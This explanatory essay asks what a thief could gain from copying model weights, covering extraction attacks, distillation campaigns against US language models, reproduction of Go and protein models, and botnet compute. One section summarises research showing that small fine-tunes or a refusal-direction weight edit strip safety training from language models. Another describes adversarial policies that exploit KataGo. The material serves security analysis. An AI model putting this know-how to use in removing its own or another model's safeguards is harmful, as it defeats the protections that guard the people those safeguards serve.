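Work on convolutional networks, the type AlphaGo uses, started later. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Lei and colleagues, 2026) recovered LeNet-5, a 1990s digit reader, from labels alone. LeNet-5 has only about 60,000 weights, though the paper calls it a large model. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also worked out the layout of such networks. The most varied one tested had three convolutional layers with one, two and three filters, compared with 256 filters per layer in AlphaGo Zero. *Model Extraction of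 Convolutional Neural Networks with Max-Pooling* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on deeper networks in the style of VGG, a family of image-recognition models. Full-sized VGG networks have over 100 million weights, but experiments often use much smaller versions, so the size of the largest convolutional network copied this way is uncertain.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in fees. In ada, that layer has about 51 million weights, as many as AlphaGo Zero. The layer is linear and turns a list of 1,024 internal numbers into a score for each of about 50,000 possible pieces of text. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only 1,024 independent ways, so a copier who collects enough of them can work out the model's width and,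 up to a linear transformation, the layer itself. The attack could not recover the earlier layers, and OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces after learning of it.

### Training an imitation

A copier who only wants accuracy can skip the equations, collect the model's answers to many inputs, and train a new network on them. Jagielski and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with 193 million weights, which its owner had trained on a billion Instagram images. They collected its answers for about 130,000 pictures. Their best copy was right on 64.5% of test images, which was slightly better than the 62.5% for a network trained in the same way on the ordinary labels, but far below the original's 84.2%.

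The results were much better on easier tasks. For photographs of house numbers, 250 answers were enough to make a copy with 95.8% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for the original. The copier in this experiment already had all of the original's training images and lacked only their labels. Few real copiers could expect to have those images.

Fidelity is harder to achieve by training. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing classifier using the same random starting weights and order of examples as the original. The copies still agreed with the original on only 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of random inputs, because tiny differences in how GPUs add numbers grow during training.

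### What AlphaGo's moves give away

The exact attacks need much more access than the public had to AlphaGo. Liu and colleagues list five assumptions behind their 2025 attack and the work it builds on, and only one of them held for AlphaGo as the public saw it.

| Assumption | AlphaGo as outsiders saw it |
|---|---|
| The copier knows the layout | yes, DeepMind published it |
| Every unit connects to all units in the next layer | no, the networks are convolutional, though attacks on these now exist |
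| The copier can choose any input, including fractions | no, outsiders saw only positions from games, and a point cannot hold half a stone |
| The copier sees the raw output | no, only the move chosen after the search |
| The network computes with 64-bit numbers | no, and Google's chips probably used 8-bit weights |

A counting argument gives a rough idea of how little the moves could reveal. A choice between 361 points carries at most log₂ 361 ≈ 8.5 bits of information. If AlphaGo makes 100 moves in a game, the game carries at most 850 bits about its weights, since the opponent's moves reveal nothing about them. Specifying 46.4 million weights of 32 bits each would then take at least

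46.4 million × 32 ÷ 850 ≈ 1.7 million games.

At one bit per weight, it would take about 55,000 games.

The argument depends on every move being a complete surprise. A strong player can predict many of AlphaGo's moves, and a predictable move carries little information, so the real number of games would be higher. On the other hand, the argument counts every combination of weights as equally likely. Many combinations play identically, and a copier would be satisfied with any of them, which lowers the number of games needed. Even with that many games, it might not be possible to work out the weights. The search makes this harder, because each move depends on evaluations of many different positions, and quite different networks could lead to the same choice.

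DeepMind has published at most a few hundred AlphaGo games, from several versions with different weights. Even 300 games of 200 moves each, all played by the same version, would contain no more than 510,000 bits (64 kilobytes), or one bit for every 91 weights. The win rates in the teaching tool add some information, but even 1,000 bits for each of its 6,000 opening sequences would total only 750 kilobytes.

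If DeepMind had let the public query the network directly, each position could have yielded a full list of 362 move probabilities, which takes up 11,584 bits at 32 bits each. By the same count, 128,000 positions, or about 1,300 games, could hold as much data as the weights. The true number would be higher because the probabilities are not independent of each other, but the estimate shows how much an owner gains by publishing only the chosen move.

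Someone could still train a network to imitate the published games. At 200 positions per game, 300 games provide 60,000 examples, about 0.2% of the human positions that DeepMind used for its first policy network. A network trained on so few examples would probably memorise them and play badly in other positions. Adding them to a large collection of human games might teach it some of AlphaGo's favourite openings. Human professionals learned from the games in much the same way, and many took up AlphaGo's habit of invading corners early. Self-play is a much better source of examples for building a program as strong as AlphaGo.

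### Distillation of language models

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation works much better against a language model than against AlphaGo, because the public can ask a language model almost anything and get long answers. An answer of 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) is about 4,000 bytes of text. Even if compressed to a tenth of that size, it would contain 3,200 bits, nearly 400 times as much information as a Go move. The answer may also include the reasoning steps, from which the student learns more than from the result alone.

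The copier uses the answers the company sells and never needs the weights file, so encryption, access controls and confidential computing offer no protection. An egress limit hardly helps either, because a billion tokens is only about 4 GB and leaves as ordinary customer traffic. The ten-bit answers that Rinberg and colleagues proposed would be an exception, because the strongest model's text would not reach customers.

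The teacher's size matters little because the number of questions a copier must ask depends mainly on which skills the copier wants. Someone who wants only the teacher's programming skills does not have to pay for answers about other subjects. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained six smaller models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples produced with its own model R1, which has 671 billion. The students became much better at mathematics despite the difference in size. However, a large teacher costs more per answer, and a small student may be unable to learn everything the teacher can do.

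### The warning of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

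The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they accuse the companies of breaking the American developers' terms of use and hiding their identities, partly by using resellers known as "transfer stations".

Developers had made similar accusations earlier. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026, Anthropic said that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on network addresses, account data and information from other companies. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would not have caught most of the fraudulent ones.

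During peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some text those models had written.

Outsiders cannot check most of the accusations, and both the American developers and the agencies have an interest in making them. Some details in the advisory are also imprecise. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of teacher models includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a month later. R1 had been public since January 2025, so those two teachers could have contributed only to later versions. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

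It is still quite plausible that large-scale distillation took place, since the agencies' totals and Anthropic's figures are of a similar order. The claim that it forms the core of the companies' development is harder to support. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, thousands of times more than a few billion. However, distilled answers are most useful in the last stages of training, where a small amount of good data can make a big difference, so the totals alone are not enough to judge the claim.

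The recommended defences rely on watching how customers use the model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as use around the clock without idle periods, new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost immediately, and groups of accounts that act in coordination. Developers can then shorten the reasoning the model shows, vary its answers, or send suspected accounts to a weaker model without telling them. But an honest company with automated software may also use a model day and night. If a developer wrongly sends that company to a weaker model, the company pays for worse answers and has no easy way to find out.

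## Training an equivalent from the published method

Training a new network from DeepMind's papers takes a great deal of computation but doesn't require AlphaGo's weights or outputs, so securing the weights and limiting queries can't prevent it. AlphaGo Zero is the obvious version to reproduce, because it learned without human games and because Silver and colleagues described its training in enough detail for others to follow.

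### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

The training system starts with random weights and repeats four steps.

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks moves at random, in proportion to how often the simulations visited them, so that the games differ. After that it plays the most visited move. It also mixes some random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves the network would ignore.
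2. For every position, the system stores the share of visits that each move received (π) and who went on to win (z, which is +1 or −1).
3. The system draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the weights to make the following sum smaller:

   (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c × (sum of the squared weights)

Here v is the network's estimate of the winner and p is its move probabilities. The first term grows as v moves away from the actual result, and the second grows as p moves away from the search's probabilities. The third keeps the weights small, with c set to 0.0001.
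4. After every 1,000 batches, the newest network plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55%, it replaces the best network and generates the self-play games.

In practice the steps ran at the same time on different machines. The loop works because the search looks ahead, which usually makes its move probabilities much better than the network's. Training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's, so the next search starts from a better network. The only outside information is the rules of Go, which determine who won each game.

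The 55% threshold filters out luck. A network only as strong as the current best would win 200 of the 400 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so it would pass only about 2% of the time. DeepMind later dropped this test for AlphaZero. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaZero reached the level of the three-day AlphaGo Zero run in eight hours, though DeepMind gave hardware details only for AlphaZero, so the two runs are hard to compare.

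### What the training cost DeepMind

Silver and colleagues give the number of games and the time per move, but not the number of machines that played the games. Multiplication gives a rough figure. If an average game lasts 200 moves, the 40-day run took

29 million games × 200 moves × 0.4 seconds ≈ 2.3 billion seconds,

or more than 73 years on one machine. To finish in 40 days, DeepMind would have needed about 670 machines playing at once. The tests added only about 4%, since roughly 3,100 new networks each played 400 games.

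The three-day run produced 4.9 million games, which took an estimated 12 machine-years, or about 1,500 machines running for three days. If each machine had four TPUs, like the one AlphaGo Zero used in its matches, the total is about 50 TPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives a figure of about 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero's main Go run, so the estimate is at least in the right range.

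The estimate could still be wrong by a factor of two or more. A machine that plays many games at once can use its chips more fully than one that runs a single search in 0.4 seconds, which would reduce the number of machines needed. Silver and colleagues also give 0.4 seconds per search for both network sizes, although the larger network needs about twice as much arithmetic per position.

### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

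Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had written an earlier Go program called Leela, did a similar calculation after the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared and started a public project, Leela Zero. Leela Zero's introductory page estimates that recomputing AlphaGo Zero's weights would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware. (Gwern's guess of two years on a laptop's GPU was for something like the 2016 version.) Pascutto split the work among volunteers, who each ran a program that played games on their own graphics card and uploaded the results. Self-play suits this arrangement because no game has to wait for another.

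According to the same page, anyone who obtained AlphaGo Zero's weights could run them in Leela Zero and have a program about as strong, given similar hardware. A thief would therefore no longer have had to write the search. They would only have had to adapt the input, because Leela Zero uses 18 input planes and AlphaGo Zero uses 17.

Facebook had enough machines to train its model, ELF OpenGo, alone. Tian and colleagues trained it on 2,000 GPUs for about 16 days and judged that it had become superhuman after nine. It had the same number of blocks and filters as the smaller AlphaGo Zero network. Their paper calls the two "arguably comparable". Nobody outside DeepMind could make a stronger claim, because they had no AlphaGo Zero to play against.

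The best evidence Facebook's team has of superhuman strength comes from a different network, a prototype from April 2018. It won all 20 games it played against four professionals from the world's top 30. The program ran on a single GPU and took 50 seconds per move, while the humans had no time limit. It also beat Leela Zero, then the strongest open-source program, by 980 games to 18. Anyone can download the prototype, but nobody can reproduce it exactly, because the team changed the code while it was training.

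The final network was stronger than the prototype, but accounts differ on how much. Tian and colleagues put the difference at about 150 Elo points, which means winning about 70% of games. Facebook AI (2019) reports that the final network won 60% of games, a difference of about 70 Elo points.

Freely released weights also speed up later reproductions. According to Wu, Leela Zero at times trained on games played by ELF OpenGo's stronger networks, and probably learned faster as a result. Leela Zero's final 40-block networks were much stronger than ELF OpenGo. Tencent also released a trained network for its program PhoenixGo, which *Learning to Play* (2026) describes as based on AlphaGo Zero's design.

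### KataGo

David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, then showed that the training could take far less computing. His program KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on at most 28 GPUs. It too started from random play and used no human games. Wu estimates that this took 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo on the same type of GPU. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, KataGo's training would cost about $31,000 and ELF OpenGo's about $1.6 million.

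| Project | Hardware | Duration | Self-play games | Final network | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs for self-play | about 16 days | about 20 million | 20 blocks, 256 filters | somewhat above the prototype that beat four top professionals 20–0 |
| Leela Zero | volunteers' computers | several years | millions | 40 blocks | well above ELF OpenGo |
| KataGo, first main run | at most 28 GPUs | 19 days | 4.2 million | 20 blocks, 256 filters | won 60–64% of games against ELF OpenGo |

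Wu retrained KataGo for about two days at a time, leaving out a different improvement each time, and measured how much longer it took to reach the same strength.

| Improvement | Why it helps | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| The network also predicts the score and who will own each point | It learns which part of the board it misjudged, and not only that it lost | 1.65 times as long |
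| Some layers receive averages and maximums over the whole board | Ordinary filters see only nearby points | 1.60 times |
| The input includes liberties, ladders and other Go facts | The network does not have to discover them | 1.55 times |
| Most moves get a short search and a few get a long one | Short searches produce more finished games, and long ones produce better move probabilities | 1.37 times |
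| The network also predicts the opponent's reply | Each position teaches it more | 1.30 times |
| The search must try some unlikely moves, but the training data leaves out most of the failed attempts | The network discovers surprising moves without learning bad ones | 1.25 times |

The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects the short tests understate the gains, since several improvements were still becoming more useful when the tests stopped. He attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering.

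Much of the saving came from having the network evaluate fewer positions. For most of the run, KataGo searched a quarter of its moves with 1,000 simulations and the rest with 200, an average of 400 per move, while ELF OpenGo used 1,600 throughout. KataGo also played about a fifth as many games, so in total it ran about one-nineteenth as many simulations. Many of these simulations also required less computation, because KataGo began with a network of 6 blocks and 96 filters, which needs about 1/24 as much arithmetic per position as the final one. It switched to the full-size network only after seven and a half days.

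One of the six improvements, including facts about Go in the network's input, was already used in AlphaGo Fan. DeepMind later dropped it to show that a program could learn without such help, but someone copying the model has no reason to avoid it. Wu mentions that several people have used his code to train a program from scratch to strong amateur level within days on a single GPU.

### Go networks that anyone can download in 2026

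Volunteers have continued KataGo's training since November 2020. By autumn 2026, according to KataGo's training site, 1,520 people had contributed 106 million games, more than three times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in 40 days. Only 62 of them contributed in the most recent week, adding over 400,000 games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) put the total computation used to train KataGo's then-latest networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the first main run.

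In August 2026 KataGo started to switch from convolutional networks to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Its strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer, and KataGo's developers think training problems are still holding it back.

KataGo's network files have grown but are still easy to move. A large convolutional network that the project adopted in April 2026 has 40 blocks and 768 channels. If its blocks follow KataGo's usual layout, it has about 236 million weights, or 944 MB at 4 bytes each, five times the size of AlphaGo Zero's larger network. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page also has a network with 6 blocks and 64 channels, which should take up about 2 MB. According to its description, it may match many of KataGo's older 10-block networks when both run the same number of simulations.

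The best networks' lead over AlphaGo Zero is uncertain, because DeepMind never released the program for a match and ratings from separate tournaments are not comparable. There is good indirect evidence for a lead, though. According to KataGo's page on its earlier runs, a 15-block network almost matched ELF OpenGo, and later networks are hundreds or even thousands of Elo points stronger than the small ones. Humans can still come close with a small handicap. In 2026, Shin Jin-seo, one of the four professionals who lost to ELF OpenGo, reportedly beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start.

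A thief who took AlphaGo Lee's weights in March 2016 would have had a program with no downloadable equal for 26 months, until Facebook released its prototype in May 2018. Stealing the AlphaGo Zero network when its paper came out in October 2017 would have given the thief that advantage for less than seven months. Since May 2018, a stolen copy of either network would have had almost no value for playing Go.

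### AlphaFold 3

Go could be a special case, because a Go program can make its own training data from the rules. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind built with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins together with other molecules, such as DNA or drugs. It is a useful comparison because it has to learn from real measurements and is also fairly small. ByteDance's reimplementation, Protenix, has about 370 million weights, or 1.5 GB at 4 bytes each.

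DeepMind published the method for AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 but withheld the code and the weights. Outsiders could use the model only through a website with a daily limit and a short list of permitted molecules. Many scientists protested that they could not check the results. In November 2024, DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and began giving the weights to approved applicants, mostly academics. Recipients may not use the model commercially, share the weights, or train similar models on its predictions.

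By then, others had nearly caught up. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released the weights of Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after the *Nature* paper. It had trained the model on 128 GPUs in about 30 days. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in November, within a week of DeepMind's own release, and allowed anyone to use it, including companies.

Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 placed 77% of small molecules correctly on PoseBusters, a standard test, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. A single test by a model's own developer is weak evidence. *FoldBench* (2025), an independent comparison, tested AlphaFold 3 against several reproductions, including Chai-1 and Boltz-1, and found AlphaFold 3 the most accurate on most tasks. In early 2026, ByteDance claimed that a new version of Protenix outperformed AlphaFold 3 even when trained on data from the same period. If that claim is correct,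 a full reproduction took a little under two years.

The AlphaGo result therefore applies to AlphaFold 3 too, but less strongly. Any Go program that wins more games can replace AlphaGo, whereas a drug company may care about one type of molecule that AlphaFold 3 still handles better. DeepMind's terms also bar such a company from using AlphaFold 3. To that company, stolen weights would have been very valuable in the summer of 2024 and somewhat valuable for perhaps another year.

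### When data or computation is the obstacle

The AlphaFold 3 reproductions depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which scientists have contributed about 200,000 measured structures over five decades. Without it, the published method would have been of little use. Drug companies hold thousands more structures that they have never published. Since 2025, several companies, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, have been using these structures to train a shared model based on the open reproduction OpenFold3, without showing the structures to each other. An outsider who knew the whole method still could not train that model, so its weights would be worth stealing as long as the data stayed private.

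Computation is a bigger obstacle for large language models than it was for Go. DeepSeek published the method for its V3 model and reported that the final training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, more than 200 times as many as KataGo's first main run, and on much faster chips. Volunteers would also find it harder to share the work, because machines training one large network have to exchange data constantly, while a machine playing a self-play game can work alone for minutes. DeepSeek did not release the training text, so even a company with enough GPUs would have to assemble its own.

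DeepSeek gives away V3's weights, so nobody needs to steal them or repeat the training run. Developers of the most capable models keep their weights and training data private and publish only part of their method. Someone who stole one of those models would avoid the cost of collecting the data, working out the rest of the method and training the model.

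## What a botnet or other holder could do with a copy

A thief who has the weights still needs machines to run them on. Getting them looked like a serious obstacle in 2016, but by the end of 2017 AlphaGo Zero needed only one machine with 4 TPUs.

### The hardware needed to play

Even AlphaGo Fan could play well on much less hardware than its 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) also reports tests of a version on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, which won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. The distributed version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, close to the 75% that a commenter in the LessWrong thread remembered. DeepMind's ratings for different amounts of hardware show that the last hundred GPUs added little.

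| Machines | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| one | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| one | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| many | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| many | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The returns diminish partly because each simulation in the search uses the results of earlier ones to choose its path. Simulations that run at the same time cannot use each other's results, so some examine positions that a step-by-step search would have skipped.

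In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Gwern priced the full set-up at Amazon's rate for spare capacity, about $0.20 per GPU per hour:

200 GPUs × $0.20 × 24 hours = $960 per day.

That is $40 an hour, or $200 for a five-hour game. At the same rate, the eight GPUs of the single-machine version would have cost $38 a day. A thief could therefore have saved 96% of the rent by using that version, which would lose about three games in four to the full one. The estimate leaves out the CPUs, though rented GPU servers usually include some.

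Electricity use fell too. *Doing more with more recent achievements in large scale deep reinforcement learning*, a set of slides that Nvidia hosts, puts AlphaGo Fan at about 40 kilowatts and AlphaGo Lee at about 10. The AlphaGo Fan figure works out to 227 watts per GPU, so it probably also leaves out the CPUs.

In 2026, a superhuman Go program runs on a good home computer. KataGo used four RTX 3090 graphics cards when it played the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, in July, according to DoNews' machine-written news item *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*. The source is weak, but the figure is plausible. Nvidia launched that card for gamers in 2020, and four of them draw about 1.4 kilowatts at full load. KataGo could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds per move, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

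KataGo needs far fewer than that to outplay humans. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) puts the superhuman threshold at 64 simulations per move for a KataGo network from late 2023. Without a graphics card, an older release of KataGo runs 5 to 20 simulations per second with the smaller networks, so 64 take between 3 and 13 seconds. Those smaller networks are weaker and would need more simulations to reach the same level. Still, a patient owner of an ordinary PC can probably have a superhuman opponent, so someone who only wants to play has no use for a botnet.

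### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

The largest known botnets have millions of devices, but few of those devices can do arithmetic quickly. In July 2025, Google sued the unidentified operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet that it said had infected more than 10 million devices. These were mostly cheap television boxes, tablets and projectors with uncertified versions of Android. Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attacks, estimated in its report on the third quarter of 2025 that another botnet, Aisuru, had between one and four million machines, largely home routers and security cameras. In January 2026, the security firm Synthient estimated that a related botnet, Kimwolf, had more than two million Android devices. These counts are rough because researchers often have to infer them from internet addresses, which change.

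Botnet operators mostly make money from the infected devices' internet connections. They flood websites with traffic, fake clicks on advertisements, and let customers route traffic through strangers' home connections. Criminals who use infected machines for computation usually mine cryptocurrency, which suits a botnet because each machine can work alone for a long time.

A television box could hold AlphaGo Zero's 186 MB network but would run it very slowly. The network needs about 33 billion operations to evaluate a position. If a cheap box performs 20 billion operations per second, which is a generous assumption, each evaluation takes 1.7 seconds. The 1,600 simulations that AlphaGo Zero ran for each move in training would then take 44 minutes. The smallest current KataGo networks, at about 2 MB, would run nearly a hundred times faster on the same box.

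### Dividing the work among infected machines

Separate games are the easiest work to divide among infected PCs, because each PC can hold the whole network and play its own opponent, exchanging only a few bytes per move. Ten thousand PCs could play ten thousand games at once, but they would play each game no better than a single PC would. There is no obvious criminal use for that many simultaneous games, except perhaps cheating on Go servers.

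turchin presumably had something else in mind, which was to replace DeepMind's 176 GPUs with infected computers that all worked on the same move. Slow connections make this much less useful. In 2016, AlphaGo's policy network took 3 milliseconds to evaluate a position, while a message between two homes and back might take 50. If a central machine sent out 1,600 positions one at a time and waited for each answer, the messages alone would take 80 seconds. One GPU could evaluate the same positions in under 5.

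Sending out many positions at once avoids most of the waiting, but the search then has to choose each position without the results of the others, so its choices are less well informed. DeepMind did this on a fast internal network and gained 250 rating points from 22 times as many GPUs. A botnet would have longer delays and would lose a machine whenever someone closed a laptop. Each machine could also search alone and combine its chosen move with the others' at the end. That would need little communication, but the machines would repeat much of each other's work.

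Training AlphaGo Zero from scratch suits a botnet better, because nearly all the computation goes into self-play games. Leela Zero spread this work lawfully across volunteers' computers. The project estimated that the training would take one ordinary computer 1,700 years. A botnet of 10,000 such computers would take 62 days if every machine ran around the clock without its owner noticing.

The computers need the latest network, however, and DeepMind's system produced a new version about every 19 minutes. On a 100-megabit connection, each computer could download the 186 MB in 15 seconds, about 1% of the interval. The sender has the harder job:

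10,000 × 186 MB = 1.86 TB per update.

A server with a 10-gigabit connection needs 25 minutes to send this much data, so the next version would be ready before the last one had reached every machine. Storing one byte per weight reduces the time to about 6 minutes, and skipping some versions would also help. With a million machines, each full-size update would take 41 hours. Sending games back is not a problem, since the data from a 200-move game takes up about 290 kilobytes.

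Adding more machines does not make up for slow ones. By simple multiplication, 10 million television boxes performing 20 billion operations per second each could complete AlphaGo Zero's 3 × 10²³ operations in 17 days. But one box would take six days to play a 200-move game, and in that time DeepMind's system would have produced more than 450 new versions of the network. The finished games would come from a long-outdated network, so they would be of little use for training.

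Adjusting the weights is much harder to spread over home connections. In the usual method, every machine works out how it would change each weight, sends the result to the others, and waits for the combined change before it continues. With 46.4 million weights, each machine sends 186 MB and receives 186 MB at every step. Uploading that at 20 megabits per second takes 74 seconds, and downloading it at about 100 megabits per second takes 15. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run had 3.1 million steps, so the transfers alone would take almost nine years.

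Newer methods need far fewer exchanges. In 2023, DeepMind researchers showed that with a method called DiLoCo, each machine can train alone for around 500 steps before the machines combine their results. At that rate, the transfers for AlphaGo Zero would take six and a half days. But a botnet's operator would hardly need this for Go, because adjusting the weights took less than 1% of the computation and a single rented server could do it.

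The new methods matter much more for language models. The company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights over the internet in 2024. In May 2025, it released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Outside contributors generated answers to training problems while a central group of machines adjusted the weights, much as in Leela Zero. Sending out each new version, about 62 GB, took 14 minutes on average. In March 2026, another group reported training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, from scratch with participants who could join without anyone's approval.

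These results weaken the assumption that a large model must be trained in a single data centre. They are not evidence that a botnet of home devices could train one, because the participants used data-centre GPUs and knew they were taking part. A 62 GB download would also exceed the memory of cameras and most home computers.

### A terabyte model on home computers

No ordinary infected machine can hold a language model with a trillion one-byte weights, because a typical home PC has perhaps 16 GB of memory. Even if the owners used none of that memory, the botnet would need 63 PCs for a single copy, each holding a few of the model's layers.

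The model would then be very slow. For each token, the first PC passes its results to the second, and so on through all 63. At 50 milliseconds per transfer, one token takes 3.2 seconds and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 53 minutes, not counting the time spent on calculation. If one PC goes offline, another has to load the same 16 GB before the chain can continue.

The idea works with willing participants and better hardware. Petals, a 2022 research project, ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-weight language model, on volunteers' graphics cards at about one token per second. A chain can also process many requests at once, so a botnet might be good enough for work that isn't urgent. A thief who could steal a trillion-weight model would probably still find it easier to rent or steal time on a few proper servers.

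### Retraining a copy and removing its restrictions

A thief with the weights can also change them. Further training usually takes much less computing power than training from scratch, because the network already has most of the abilities it needs. Prime Intellect, for instance, made INTELLECT-2 by further training an open model from Alibaba.

A thief would gain little by modifying a copy of AlphaGo. Its filters would work on a smaller board, but its final layers connect to all 361 points, so a thief who wanted a 13 × 13 version would have to replace those layers and train the new ones. More self-play might make the program somewhat stronger. It has no restrictions to remove, since it will play any legal move in any position.

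Language models do have restrictions, but someone with a copy can weaken or avoid most of them. Some are separate programs on the developer's server that check questions and answers, and a stolen weights file does not include them. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid much of that training. They used OpenAI's retraining service, which OpenAI could monitor and close, but nobody can monitor or stop retraining on a thief's private copy. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal in 13 open models, with up to 72 billion weights, depended largely on a single pattern in the models' internal values, and that a small change to the weights could suppress it.

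Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training text is a more durable defence, because a thief cannot quickly undo it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on this material. The protection is incomplete, because the models could still use such information if someone included it in the question.

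### Finding a Go program's weaknesses

A holder can also play against a copy millions of times in private and look for its mistakes. Researchers did this to KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using programs trained only to beat it.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Their program, the adversary, started from random weights and trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would choose moves the same way it did. It first played an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time it won often enough.

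The first successful adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, about 0.13% of what KataGo had used. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for KataGo, that is roughly $1,200. The adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. KataGo passed too early, while the adversary still had stones in what looked like KataGo's territory. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and under the computer rules those stones stopped KataGo from counting the territory.

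With a simple rule added about when it may pass, KataGo won all 1,000 games against this adversary. The researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired program. The training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and would cost $133,000 at the same price. The new adversary found a much deeper flaw. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture.

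This cyclic attack also worked when KataGo used search, winning 97.3% of games at 4,096 simulations per move. When KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which takes more than an hour on expensive home hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from cyclic positions. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo trained this way and tried two other defences. They ran nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, and replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. The table gives the results for the versions of KataGo.

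| Defence | New attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| cyclic positions in training, to May 2023 | retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| the same, to December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| the same, to December 2023 | another cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| the same, to May 2024 | cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| nine rounds of attack and defence | the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
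| nine rounds of attack and defence | a new attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then forbids the recapture it needs. The new attacker in the last row used less than 5% as much computation as the defender. The defences helped somewhat, because each protected version rarely lost to the attacks used in its own training, and attacks took more computation against versions that searched more. But humans can easily learn to avoid all the cyclic variants, while KataGo seems to have to learn each one separately.

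The original cyclic attack also beat the transformer, which the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes as just short of superhuman strength. KataGo's own switch to transformers in August 2026 is therefore unlikely to fix the problem by itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program only plays an opponent with the same blind spots.

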